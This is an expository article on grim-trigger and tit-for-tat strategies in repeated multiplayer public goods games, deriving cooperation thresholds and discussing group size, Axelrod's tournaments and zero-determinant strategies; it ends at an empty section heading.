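# Tit-for-tat and trigger strategies in repeated public goods games with many players

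## The repeated public goods game and its two basic strategies

A public goods game models a group in which each member can contribute to something that benefits everyone. Economists run it as a laboratory experiment, and biologists use it to study how cooperation evolves. Four farmers who share an irrigation canal are in roughly this situation. When one of them spends a day clearing the canal, all four farms get more water, so a farmer who stays at home benefits without doing the work.

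If the group meets only once, each member does best by contributing nothing. If the same members meet repeatedly, they can base their contributions on what the others did before, which can make contributing worthwhile for everyone. Two basic strategies use past behavior in this way. Under the grim trigger, a player contributes until someone fails to, and then never contributes again. Under tit-for-tat, a player contributes in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Both strategies are easiest to understand with two players, and larger groups raise additional problems.

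### One round of the game

Each of n players chooses whether to pay a cost c into a common pool. To pay is to *contribute*, and not to pay is to *defect*. The pool then grows by a *multiplication factor* r, a number greater than 1 but less than n, and every player receives an equal share of it, including those who paid nothing. If j of the other players contribute, a player's payoff is:

- rc(j + 1)/n − c for contributing
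- rcj/n for defecting

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) uses the same payoffs for what it calls the traditional public goods game. Some papers, such as *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (2014), also count the money that a defector keeps. This adds c to every payoff and doesn't change how the payoffs compare.

The fraction r/n is the *marginal return*, the amount a player gets back from each unit they contribute. Because r is less than n, the marginal return is below 1, and contributing leaves a player c(1 − r/n) worse off than defecting, however many others contribute. The group as a whole gains from each contribution, because it costs c and adds rc to the total the members receive.

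Take four players, a cost of 1 and a multiplication factor of 1.6. The marginal return is 0.4, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Defecting earns 0.6 more than contributing in every row, yet four players who all defect earn nothing, while four who all contribute earn 0.6 each. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. The one-round game has exactly one, in which everybody defects. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, because any one player could raise their payoff from 0.6 to 1.2 by defecting, which would leave the other three with 0.2 each. With two players, this is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a pair who would both gain from cooperating but are each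 tempted not to. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) treats the public goods game as a prisoner's dilemma with n players.

Treating every contribution as equally valuable is a simplification. *The role of decentralized punishment*, a textbook chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes a group whose output rises by less with each additional contributor. Defecting is still best in a single round of that game if an extra contribution always yields less than n times its cost. Above that level, a contributor's own share would cover the cost, and the dilemma would disappear. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) define a wider family of such dilemmas in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*. In all of them, players do better when more of the others contribute, defectors earn more than contributors in any mixed group,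 and everyone prefers full contribution to none.

### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, a player's move can affect what the others do later, so a strategy must specify a move for every possible history of play. To compare strategies, one weighs later payoffs against earlier ones using the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1. It can represent either the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this one's or the chance that there is a next round, and the mathematics is the same. A payoff of x in every round is worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ). If δ is the chance of another round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so δ = 0.9 means an average of ten rounds.

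Nobody knows which round will be the last, which matters because players who know may defect from the start. Suppose everyone knows that the game has ten rounds. In round ten, all players defect because no one can reward or punish them afterwards. Their moves in round nine therefore cannot influence round ten, so they defect in round nine as well. The same argument, called backward induction, extends back to round one. It depends on each player being certain that the others reason this way. According to FAO's chapter, David Kreps and other theorists found that even a small suspicion that the other player uses tit-for-tat can make cooperation worthwhile until near the end of a long game of known length.

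Repetition also allows empty threats. A player might threaten a punishment that would also hurt them and that they would not carry out if someone defected. Nash equilibrium does not rule out such threats, because nobody defects in equilibrium and so nobody has to act on them. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. It therefore requires that a player who has just seen a defection find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment.

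Defection by everyone is an equilibrium of the single round, and it remains one when the game is repeated. If everyone else defects in every round whatever happens, a player's best reply is to do the same. Repetition therefore adds equilibria in which players contribute, without removing the one in which they never do.

### The grim trigger with two players

Suppose two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and the multiplication factor is 1.5, so the marginal return is 0.75. Each earns 0.5 if both contribute and 0 if both defect. If only one contributes, the contributor earns −0.25 and the defector 0.75.

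Suppose that both use the grim trigger, which means that each contributes until anyone defects and then defects for ever. A player who keeps to the plan earns 0.5 in every round, worth 0.5/(1 − δ). A player who defects now earns 0.75 in this round and 0 from then on, because the other player will never contribute again and there is nothing to gain from contributing alone. Keeping to the plan is at least as good if

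0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.75, that is, if δ ≥ 1/3.

The defector gains 0.25 once and loses 0.5 in each later round. The gain equals the total discounted loss when δ = 1/3. For any multiplication factor r between 1 and 2, this threshold is (2 − r)/r, so players need less patience to cooperate when the pool is more productive.

Players would also carry out the threat. After a defection, each expects the other to defect for ever, so defecting is the best reply. The grim trigger is thus a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3.

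Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used threats of this kind to support outcomes that are better for all players than the single-round equilibrium ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). Most research on subgame-perfect equilibrium in repeated games continued to ignore discounting until shortly before 1986, when Fudenberg and Maskin named Friedman as an early exception. Without discounting, there would be no dividing line to calculate, because any permanent loss would outweigh any one-time gain.

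### Tit-for-tat with two players

A player who uses tit-for-tat contributes in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The player punishes one defection with one defection, and stops punishing as soon as the other player contributes again.

To see whether tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, one looks for the best reply to it. The opponent's next move depends only on one's own last move, so only three replies need checking: always contribute, always defect, or alternate between defecting and contributing. FAO's chapter works through these three for a general prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above they are worth:

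- 0.5/(1 − δ) for always contributing
- 0.75 for always defecting
- (0.75 − 0.25δ)/(1 − δ²) for alternating

Always contributing is at least as good as either alternative when δ is at least 1/3. The same threshold applies to defecting once and then contributing in every later round. The player gains 0.25 in the first round but loses 0.75 in the next, when they contribute while the opponent retaliates. The discounted loss, 0.75δ, is at least as large as the gain when δ is at least 1/3. Tit-for-tat therefore deters defection at the same level of patience as the grim trigger, although its punishment can end after one round.

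Tit-for-tat differs from the grim trigger in what happens after a defection. Suppose Ann and Ben both use tit-for-tat, and Ann has just defected once while Ben contributed. Ben now defects and Ann contributes, and they swap roles every round from then on. With δ = 0.9, this alternation is worth about 2.8 to Ben, counting from his first retaliation. If he contributes instead of retaliating, both players contribute from then on, which is worth 5 to him. Ben would therefore rather not retaliate, and Ann can work that out in advance. Ben has the same preference at every δ above 1/3, while below 1/3 tit-for-tat does not deter defection in the first place. Tit-for-tat is thus a Nash equilibrium for patient players, but it is subgame perfect only at exactly δ = 1/3.

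Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. In the first, 14 scientists submitted programs that played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with 200 rounds per match. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport had entered, was the simplest of the 14 and scored the most points. It won again in a second tournament with 63 programs, where the players did not know how long the matches would last.

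The grim trigger competed under Friedman's name in the first tournament. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reprint the full table of scores in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (this is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol). The grim trigger came seventh of 15, averaging 473 points a match against 504 for tit-for-tat; two programs that always cooperated would have scored 600 each. Against the random program, the grim trigger scored 598 and tit-for-tat 441. Against the program Downing, which sometimes defected first, the grim trigger scored only 207 and tit-for-tat 597, because the grim trigger kept punishing an opponent that would have gone back to cooperating.

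Tit-for-tat owed part of its success to the rules of the contest. A player who uses it can never score more than the opponent in a match, so it would have come last if Axelrod had counted matches won. Rapoport and colleagues also re-ran the first tournament in two stages, dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five and letting the group winners meet in a final. Over all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the time, while the most successful program won 30 per cent.

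Tit-for-tat's success also depended on the field of opponents. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code running and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the repeats, but it fell out of the top ten when each move had a 1 per cent chance of flipping by accident. In a field of 272 programs, the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th, and it was not tit-for-tat. The tournaments are good evidence that a simple reciprocal rule can do well among opponents who are mostly willing to cooperate, but they provide no evidence about groups because every match had two players.

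### Why two players are a special case

With two players, withholding a contribution in response to a defection hurts only the defector. If Ann defects and Ben withholds his next contribution, Ann loses 0.75. In the four-player game with Carla and Dev, where the multiplication factor is 1.6, Ann loses 0.4 when Ben withholds his contribution, but so do Carla and Dev, who had both contributed. Ben cannot withhold his contribution from Ann alone, because the pool pays everyone equally.

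In a two-player game, each player can also work out whether the other defected. If the pool holds one contribution and Ben made it, he knows that Ann defected. In a group of four, if Ben contributed and the pool holds three contributions, he knows only that one of the other three defected. Laboratory experiments and models differ in how much players learn about each other's choices. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) assumes that players know how many contributed in the last round but not who.

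The definition of grim trigger works for any number of players, since the strategy depends only on whether anyone has ever defected. Tit-for-tat is harder to extend because there is no single "other player" to copy. A player could defect if at least one of the others defected in the previous round, only if most of them did, or with a probability that depends on how many did. These rules lead to different results.

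### What the different kinds of evidence can answer

Knight and colleagues distinguish three ways researchers have judged strategies for repeated games: whether they form Nash equilibria, whether they emerge and persist under evolution, and how they score in tournaments. Equilibrium theory gives exact conditions, such as the 1/3 above, under which players who expect the others to follow a strategy have no reason to deviate from it. It cannot explain how players come to expect this, and always defecting is also an equilibrium. Researchers use evolutionary models to study how strategies arise. Hilbe and colleagues, for instance, start some of their simulations from a population of defectors and let strategies with higher payoffs spread by imitation. The results of such models, like those of tournaments, depend on which strategies are included.

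Experiments with people test the theory's assumption that real players condition their contributions on those of others. However, experimenters can see only players' moves, not their strategies. A player who stops contributing after someone else defects may be using the grim trigger or tit-for-tat, or may have lost interest.

When the players are software, researchers can sometimes inspect their strategies. They can train learning algorithms on the repeated game from scratch and examine the resulting rules, or test agents built on language models, which have already learned from human writing. The players in these tests are often all copies of the same agent, and success among copies is weak evidence of how an agent would do with unfamiliar players. Programs in everyday use, such as those for sharing files, do interact with unfamiliar players, but what their users gain and lose seldom matches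 the model's payoffs, and researchers cannot re-run them with a different multiplication factor.

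## How the grim trigger makes contributing pay in a group of any size

When everyone in a group uses the grim trigger, a player who defects gains once and then permanently loses the benefit of the others' contributions. With two players, the loss outweighs the gain when δ is above (2 − r)/r. The same comparison gives a threshold for any number of players. Whether the threshold rises or falls as the group grows depends on how the value of a contribution changes when more people share it.

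### The condition for n players

Suppose all n players use the grim trigger. As long as everyone contributes c, each player gets rc back from the pool and so earns (r − 1)c per round.

A player who defects while the other n − 1 contribute gains c(1 − r/n) at once, as in the one-round game. From the next round on nobody contributes, so the defector gives up (r − 1)c in every later round. Those losses are worth δ(r − 1)c + δ²(r − 1)c + …, which adds up to δ(r − 1)c/(1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good as defecting if

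c(1 − r/n) ≤ δ(r − 1)c/(1 − δ).

The cost c cancels out. Multiplying both sides by n(1 − δ) gives (n − r)(1 − δ) ≤ δn(r − 1), and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

In the four-player game with a cost of 1 and r = 1.6, a defector gains 0.6 once and loses 0.6 in each later round, so the threshold for δ is 0.5. A game with δ = 0.5 lasts only two rounds on average. At δ = 0.9, the future losses are worth 5.4, nine times the gain.

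No other strategy can sustain full contribution with less patience. A player who defects in every round earns at least 0 whatever the others do, and the grim trigger holds a defector to exactly 0, so no harsher punishment exists. In *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks*, Li, Wu and Su prove a version of this for networks of overlapping groups: full contribution is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when the grim trigger is such an equilibrium. For a single group of equal players, their condition reduces to the formula above.

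### Why players would carry out the threat

The grim trigger is subgame perfect if no player can gain, after any possible history, by changing a single move and then returning to the strategy. This follows from a standard result, the one-step deviation principle. There are infinitely many histories to check, but *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), which applies the principle to two players, divides them into those after which the grim trigger prescribes contributing and those after which it prescribes defecting. The same division works for n players.

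If nobody has ever defected, the strategy prescribes contributing, which is worthwhile when players are patient enough to meet the threshold above. If anyone has defected, the strategy prescribes defecting. A player who contributed instead would lose c(1 − r/n) in that round, and the others would go on defecting. Defecting is therefore the best reply however patient the player is.

The threat is credible because the punishment, in which nobody contributes, is the equilibrium of the one-round game. Once the others stop contributing, each player does best by stopping too, whether or not they defected first. Punishing therefore requires no sacrifice, whereas Ben, who used tit-for-tat against Ann, had to give up a profitable return to cooperation.

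### Whether larger groups need more patience

When a group grows, either r or r/n can stay the same, but not both. The threshold moves in opposite directions in the two cases:

| Players | Threshold with r fixed at 1.6 | Threshold with r/n fixed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

With r fixed, full contribution earns each player 0.6 per round in a group of any size, so the loss from punishment stays the same. The gain from defecting grows with group size, because a contributor gets back a smaller share of their own contribution. It rises from 0.6 with four players to 0.84 with ten, but it can never exceed 1, the cost of contributing. The threshold therefore levels off at 1/r, which is 0.625 here.

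If r/n stays at 0.4 as the group grows, the temptation stays at 0.6 but the punishment increases. Each additional member adds 0.4 per round to what everyone earns under full contribution, and a defector loses all of those earnings. When everyone contributes, each player earns 3 per round in a group of ten, compared with 0.6 in a group of four. If m is the marginal return r/n, contributing pays when δ ≥ (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)), and this threshold falls towards zero as n grows.

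Which case applies depends on what the group produces. If farmers clear a canal and divide the water, another farm reduces everyone's share, so r is the natural quantity to hold fixed. If they build a wall that protects the whole valley from floods, another farm doesn't change how much each contribution is worth to each farmer, which corresponds to a fixed r/n.

This distinction matters for Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that the temptation to free-ride makes larger groups less effective. Cheikbossian (2019), in *Group Cooperation against an Incumbent*, sums up the theory as holding that collective action must eventually break down when a group becomes very large. He adds that many later writers expected the same in repeated games. When r is fixed, the formula supports part of this, since larger groups need more patience. But it doesn't predict a breakdown, because players with δ above 1/r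 can sustain full contribution in a group of any size. When r/n is fixed, larger groups need less patience.

Larger groups also sustain cooperation more easily in other models with a fixed benefit per member. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, found that the critical discount factor falls to zero as the group grows, if the level of provision stays the same. Cheikbossian studied a group whose members spend effort to win a shared prize from a single opponent. When both sides value the prize equally, his formula gives a critical discount factor of about 0.42 for three members and 0.17 for ten. The members' joint gain from cooperating grows with the group, so each member loses more from a permanent return to non-cooperation.

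*Cooperation with Network Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2012) compares the two kinds of good in a model where members may see only some of the others' actions. Larger groups typically sustain more cooperation when the benefit per member is fixed, and less when it shrinks in proportion to group size. The result for shrinking benefits depends on limited observation, because news of a defection reaches a smaller fraction of a large group in a given time. If every member could see all the others' actions, Wolitzky's formula would give slightly more cooperation in larger groups even with shrinking benefits. Contributors in this model receive no part of their own contribution, so their temptation to defect doesn't grow with the group. In the public goods game it does, and that alone raises the threshold in the column for fixed r.

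Wang and Zudenkova (2016), in *Non-monotonic group-size effect in repeated provision of public goods*, model groups whose members are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute. They find that adding members encourages cooperation in small groups, but free-riding dominates in relatively large ones.

An experimenter who wants to isolate other effects of group size can keep the threshold constant. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, did this for groups of two to nine by keeping the payoffs to a lone defector, a lone contributor and the members of a unanimous group the same at every size. In the public goods game, keeping the threshold at 0.5 only requires raising r from 1.6 with four players to 1.82 with ten, and r stays below 2 however large the group is.

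### How many other equilibria there are

The grim trigger can support many outcomes besides full contribution. By the original *folk theorem*, a Nash equilibrium can produce any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them, provided that players are patient enough. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it.

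Those equilibria may rely on punishments that hurt the punishers. Friedman's threats do not, but they support only outcomes that everyone prefers to the single-round equilibrium. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) extended subgame perfection to the wider range of payoffs for all two-player games and, under a condition on the possible payoffs, for larger groups. In their proof for larger groups, players hold a defector for a limited time to the lowest payoff they can impose, and the punishers later receive a reward.

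In the public goods game, the worst the others can do to a player is contribute nothing, which is also what happens in the single-round equilibrium. Friedman's simple threat therefore supports every outcome in which all players have an average payoff above zero, without the need for more complicated punishments.

Many of those outcomes are wasteful or unfair. In the four-player game with r = 1.6, suppose that Ann, Ben and Carla contribute in every round and Dev never does. The three contributors earn 0.2 each per round and Dev earns 1.2. If any of the three stops, all three stop for ever. A contributor who defects gets 0.8 once and nothing afterwards, so it is worth continuing when 0.2/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.8, or δ ≥ 0.75. At δ = 0.9, this is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. All four could also contribute only in every second round, which is an equilibrium when δ is at least about 0.71 and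 yields half as much as full contribution.

The theorem excludes some arrangements. If only Ann and Ben contributed in every round, each would lose 0.2 per round and would do better by defecting. But patient players still have many equilibria, including the one in which nobody ever contributes, and the theorem does not predict which one a group will reach.

### What a known last round changes

All these equilibria need an uncertain ending. A threat works only if defecting would leave a player worse off in later rounds than contributing would. In a known last round, everyone defects whatever happened before, so players can't be punished for defecting in the round before it. By backward induction, the same is true of every earlier round. Klumpp (2010), in *Finitely Repeated Voluntary Provision of a Public Good*, notes that zero contribution in every round is then the only subgame-perfect outcome.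 Adding players or raising r does not restore the threat as long as r is below n.

Experimental groups nevertheless contribute in games of fixed length. Klumpp draws on Isaac and Walker's 1988 results for groups of four and ten, with marginal returns of 0.3 and 0.75. At a marginal return of 0.3, groups of ten contributed a larger fraction of their money than groups of four. At 0.75, the two sizes did not differ significantly. With the multiplication factor held at 3 (four players at 0.75 compared with ten at 0.3), the smaller groups contributed more. The significant differences go in the direction the infinite-game formula would predict, although the formula does not strictly apply to a game with a known end.

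Klumpp's explanation is that players get a little satisfaction, apart from money, from contributing when others contribute too. Even a weak preference like this gives the single round a second equilibrium, in which everyone contributes a small amount. Players prefer this to no one contributing, so they have something to lose in the last round. These small potential losses add up over several final rounds, and the threat of them can support larger contributions earlier. If the game is long enough, players can contribute a great deal until near the end. Contributions begin to fall when a certain number of rounds remain, however long the game has run. Players who settle for payoffs slightly below the best available produce a similar pattern.

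Doubt about the other players can have the same effect, but in Fudenberg and Maskin's analysis the effect is much weaker in larger groups. They suppose that each player has a small probability of being committed to the grim trigger regardless of payoffs. A selfish player then contributes early on, because defecting would forfeit the chance of long cooperation with committed players. Their proof relies on the case in which *all* the others are committed. If each player is committed with probability 0.1, the probability of that case is 0.1 with two players and 0.001 with four. At r = 1.6, their proof guarantees contributions while at least 17 rounds remain in the two-player game, but the four-player game needs about 3,000 remaining rounds. These bounds are cautious, so contributions could continue for longer.

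### How a legal minimum can weaken the threat

Requiring everyone to contribute a minimum amount helps a group in a single round, because members who would have contributed little must contribute more. In a repeated game, the rule also protects defectors from the full consequences of a breakdown in cooperation.

İriş (2025), in *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game*, studies groups that agree to contribute more than an enforceable minimum and punish any shortfall by contributing only the minimum from then on. A higher minimum lowers the temptation to defect, because a defector cannot cut their contribution as far. It also makes the punishment milder, because everyone keeps contributing the minimum after cooperation ends. İriş calculated how patient players must be to sustain cooperation under two families of payoffs in which extra provision typically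 becomes less valuable as the total grows. In every case he computed, the milder punishment outweighed the lower temptation, so players needed more patience when the minimum was higher.

Suppose four players can contribute any amount, and each receives a benefit equal to the natural logarithm of the total. They agree to contribute 1 each, which is best for the group. After subtracting their contributions, each earns 0.39 per round. Without a legal minimum, a defector contributes nothing and earns 1.10 in that round, and everyone earns −0.25 per round after cooperation breaks down. The threshold discount factor is 0.53. If the law requires at least 0.5 from each player, a defector earns only 0.75, but everyone still earns 0.19 per round afterwards. The threshold rises to 0.65, so a group with a discount factor of 0.6 could sustain the agreement before the law but not after it.

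In the standard public goods game, where every contribution is worth the same, a legal minimum of 40 per cent of c reduces both the gain from defecting and the loss in each later round by 40 per cent, so the threshold stays at (n − r)/(r(n − 1)). The minimum does harm in İriş's model because returns diminish. It secures the first and most valuable units of provision, which the group would otherwise lose if cooperation broke down.

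İriş's conclusion also assumes that the group could agree on a higher voluntary contribution. He acknowledges that a minimum helps if it exceeds anything the group could have agreed on and sustained. He gives the example of taxes, since citizens would be unlikely to fund large public projects voluntarily.

### What the result assumes

The derivation assumes that all members are alike. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, point out that reciprocity requires players to be equal enough that cooperating and defecting have similar consequences for each. Li and colleagues' condition gives a precise limit on inequality when members own different amounts and contribute everything they have. In the four-player game with r = 1.6, each member receives 40 per cent of the total paid in. A member who supplies more than 40 per cent of the total therefore loses money even when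 everyone contributes, and the threat of ending cooperation cannot keep them contributing. Members may also differ in patience, as in the groups studied by Haag and Lagunoff (2002) in *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*. If the grim trigger requires everyone to contribute, even the least patient member's δ must reach the threshold.

Four further assumptions concern what players know and do:

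- Everyone learns after each round whether all the others contributed. The total in the pool is enough for this, because the grim trigger does not require players to identify the defector.
- Nobody defects by mistake, since a single slip would end cooperation for good.
- Each player expects the others to use the grim trigger. Someone who contributes alone in the first round of the four-player game loses 0.6.
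- Players do not renegotiate after a defection. All of them would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, show that this possibility can limit the cooperation that threats sustain.

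## What tit-for-tat becomes with more than two players

Since a group offers no single move to copy, tit-for-tat needs a new rule for more than two players. There are two main ways to extend the strategy, and both have players contribute in the first round:

- Under *threshold tit-for-tat*, a player contributes if at least k of the other players contributed in the last round. The most demanding version, *strict tit-for-tat*, sets k at n − 1, so every other player must have contributed.
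- Under *proportional tit-for-tat*, a player contributes with a probability equal to the share of the other players who contributed in the last round.

Suppose Ann defected in the last round while Ben, Carla and Dev contributed. Ben saw two of the other three contribute, so he contributes again if k is 1 or 2 and defects if k is 3. Under the proportional rule, he contributes with probability 2/3. With two players, strict and proportional tit-for-tat are both the same as ordinary tit-for-tat, but in larger groups they behave very differently.

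### Why a tolerant threshold fails

Suppose all four players use threshold tit-for-tat with k = 2, and the multiplication factor is 1.6 as before. If Ann defects, Ben, Carla and Dev each still see two others contribute, so all three keep contributing. Ann can defect in every round and earn 1.2 each time instead of 0.6, while the others earn 0.2.

The same happens for any k below n − 1. After one player defects, each of the others still sees n − 2 contributors, which is enough for them to keep contributing. The defector loses nothing later, so full contribution is not a Nash equilibrium at any discount factor.

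If ten players use k = 6, three of them can defect without causing the others to stop contributing, because each of the seven remaining contributors still sees six others. If a fourth defects, each remaining contributor sees only five others, and they all stop.

In *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), the political theorist Michael Taylor described equilibria at this limit, in which k + 1 players use threshold tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Each of the k + 1 contributors knows that defecting will make the others stop contributing. If more players contributed conditionally, any one of them could defect unpunished. With fewer, the contributors would all stop after the first round, so each would do better to defect from the start.

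A contributor in such a group earns (r(k + 1)/n − 1)c per round. By defecting, they would get rkc/n once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good if

δ ≥ (n − r)/(rk).

With four players and k = 2, as in the earlier arrangement where Ann, Ben and Carla contribute and Dev never does, the threshold is 0.75. The threshold is below 1 only when k + 1 is greater than n/r, because otherwise the contributors lose money even if they all keep contributing. At r = 1.6, the smallest possible set of contributors is three players out of four, seven out of ten or 63 out of 100.

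These equilibria create a conflict over who contributes. When seven of ten players contribute, each contributor earns 0.12 per round and each defector earns 1.12. Everyone would rather be one of the three defectors, and there are 120 ways to choose them. If one player could convince the other nine early on that he or she would never contribute, the seven contributors would have to come from those nine.

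### Strict tit-for-tat acts like the grim trigger

Strict tit-for-tat does punish a lone defector, but in a group of three or more the punishment never ends. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla all use it, and Ann defects once, in round 2:

| Round | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contributes | contributes | contributes |
| 2 | defects | contributes | contributes |
| 3 | contributes | defects | defects |
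| 4 | defects | defects | defects |

In round 3, Ann contributes because both of the others contributed in round 2, while Ben and Carla defect because Ann defected in round 2. In round 4, Ann defects in response to their defections. Ben and Carla also defect, although Ann contributed in round 3, because each saw the other defect. All three defect in every later round. Ann could not restart cooperation by contributing alone, because Ben and Carla would still be responding to each other's defections. With only two players, Ben would have responded only to Ann's contribution and would have contributed again in round 4.

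A player who defects against a group using strict tit-for-tat therefore loses as much as under the grim trigger, so the threshold for δ is again (n − r)/(r(n − 1)), or 0.5 in the four-player game. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* proves that strict tit-for-tat is "neutrally stable" if the game is likely enough to continue. This means that players who try something else cannot do better in a population where everyone else uses it.

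The two strategies differ in what the player who defected does next. Under strict tit-for-tat, Ann contributes in round 3 while the others defect. She loses money and gains nothing later, because Ben and Carla will defect whatever she does. She would prefer to defect, so strict tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect at any discount factor in groups of three or more. Under the grim trigger, Ann would defect in round 3, which is her best reply.

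### Four conditions for sustaining full contribution

Many other rules depend only on the last round. In a group of four, a player may have contributed or defected, and zero to three of the others may have contributed, which makes eight situations. There are 2⁸ = 256 rules that prescribe a definite move in each situation.

Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas*, identified which rules of this kind can sustain full contribution as a Nash equilibrium. They compared average payoffs over an endless game without discounting. If everyone uses the same rule and starts by contributing, it must meet four conditions:

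1. If everyone contributed in the last round, the player contributes again.
2. If the player contributed and exactly one other player defected, the player defects.
3. If the player defected and exactly one other player contributed, the player may contribute again only if this would not make defection profitable for that other player.
4. If nobody contributed, the player may contribute again only if this would not make defection profitable for someone who never contributes.

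The first condition keeps cooperation going as long as nobody defects. The second ensures that a single defection has a consequence. Threshold tit-for-tat with k below n − 1 fails the second condition.

The third and fourth conditions limit how the group may return to contributing after it has punished someone. Suppose Ann defects, the others defect in response, and Ann then contributes alone. She earns 1.2 and then −0.6 over these two rounds, an average of 0.3, compared with 0.6 under full contribution, so the others can safely contribute again afterwards. In any public goods game the two payoffs add up to (r − 1)c, which is what she would earn in one round of full contribution, so the third condition always holds.

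The fourth condition is harder to meet. Suppose the others contribute again after a round in which nobody did, and Ann never contributes. She earns 1.2 and 0 in alternate rounds, for an average of 0.6. She would earn the same by contributing, so the condition just holds. In general it requires r to be at least 2n/(n + 1), which approaches 2 as the group grows. The all-or-none strategy, under which players contribute after a round in which everyone or no one did, depends on this condition.

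The conditions do not restrict what players do after two or more of them defect in the same round while others contribute. Nash equilibrium covers only deviations by one player at a time, and the rest of the group always move together if they follow the same rule. This leaves four of the eight situations in the four-player game unrestricted. At r = 1.6, 64 of the 256 rules meet all four conditions, and 32 would if r were slightly lower.

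Some of these rules punish a lone defector for only one round. Suppose players contribute if all the others did, or if exactly one player in the group did. After Ann defects, she contributes alone in the next round while the others defect. Exactly one player has then contributed, so everyone contributes in the following round. Ann gains 0.6 by defecting and loses 1.2 a round later, which deters her when δ is at least 0.5. This is the same threshold as for the grim trigger, just as it was for ordinary tit-for-tat with two players. A defector in a group can therefore restore cooperation, but only if the others treat a lone contribution as the signal to start again, which players using strict tit-for-tat do not do.

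### How proportional tit-for-tat ties a payoff to the average

One way to play proportional tit-for-tat is to pick one of the other players at random and copy their last move. If Ben does this after seeing two of the other three contribute, he contributes with probability 2/3, as the rule requires.

When everyone uses the rule, one player on average copies each contribution, so the expected number of contributors stays the same from round to round. The actual number drifts at random until everyone contributes or everyone defects, and then stays there. If one player defects once in a group of n players, where n is at least three, the group therefore returns to full contribution with probability (n − 1)/n and stops contributing for good with probability 1/n. For four players, the chance of a permanent breakdown is 25 per cent, whereas under strict tit-for-tat a breakdown is certain.

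Hilbe and colleagues showed that proportional tit-for-tat is also what they call a *fair* strategy. In an endless game without discounting, a player who uses it earns the same as the average of the other players, whatever the others do. In the public goods game, this is because the player keeps copying randomly chosen members, and so contributes as often as the average other member in the long run. Everyone receives the same share of the pool, so payoffs differ only because some players contribute more often than others.

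This does not make payoffs equal across the group. Suppose that Ann uses proportional tit-for-tat, Ben always contributes, and Carla and Dev never do. Ann contributes in a third of the rounds, and the average payoffs per round are as follows:

| Player | How often they contribute | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 of rounds | 0.20 |
| Ben | every round | −0.47 |
| Carla | never | 0.53 |
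| Dev | never | 0.53 |

The other three earn 0.20 on average, the same as Ann. But Ben loses money, and Ann's strategy doesn't compensate him or give him more than it gives Carla and Dev. With two players, the average of the others is the other player's payoff, so tit-for-tat does equalise payoffs.

If all members but one use proportional tit-for-tat, however, payoffs do become equal. Each of those members earns the average of everyone else's payoff, and so earns the group average, which means the remaining member must earn it too. Since the group average can't exceed the payoff from full contribution, no one can gain by deviating alone. Without discounting, proportional tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium for any r between 1 and n.

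Fair strategies belong to a larger family called *zero-determinant* strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in the two-player game in 2012. A player who uses one enforces a fixed linear relation between their own payoff and the average payoff of the others. Besides fair strategies, Hilbe and colleagues describe *extortionate* ones, which can put a player above the average, and *generous* ones, which can leave a player below it. When a generous player earns less than they would if everyone contributed fully, the others' average payoff falls short of that amount by less.

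One player's power to extort shrinks as the group grows. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert and Cao, 2019) gives the exact limit for the public goods game. At r = 1.6, an extortionist in a group of four can hold the others' average payoff down to about 17 per cent of the extortionist's payoff, but in a group of 100 only down to about 37 per cent. If every player in the group extorts, they all earn nothing.

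### How much patience proportional tit-for-tat needs

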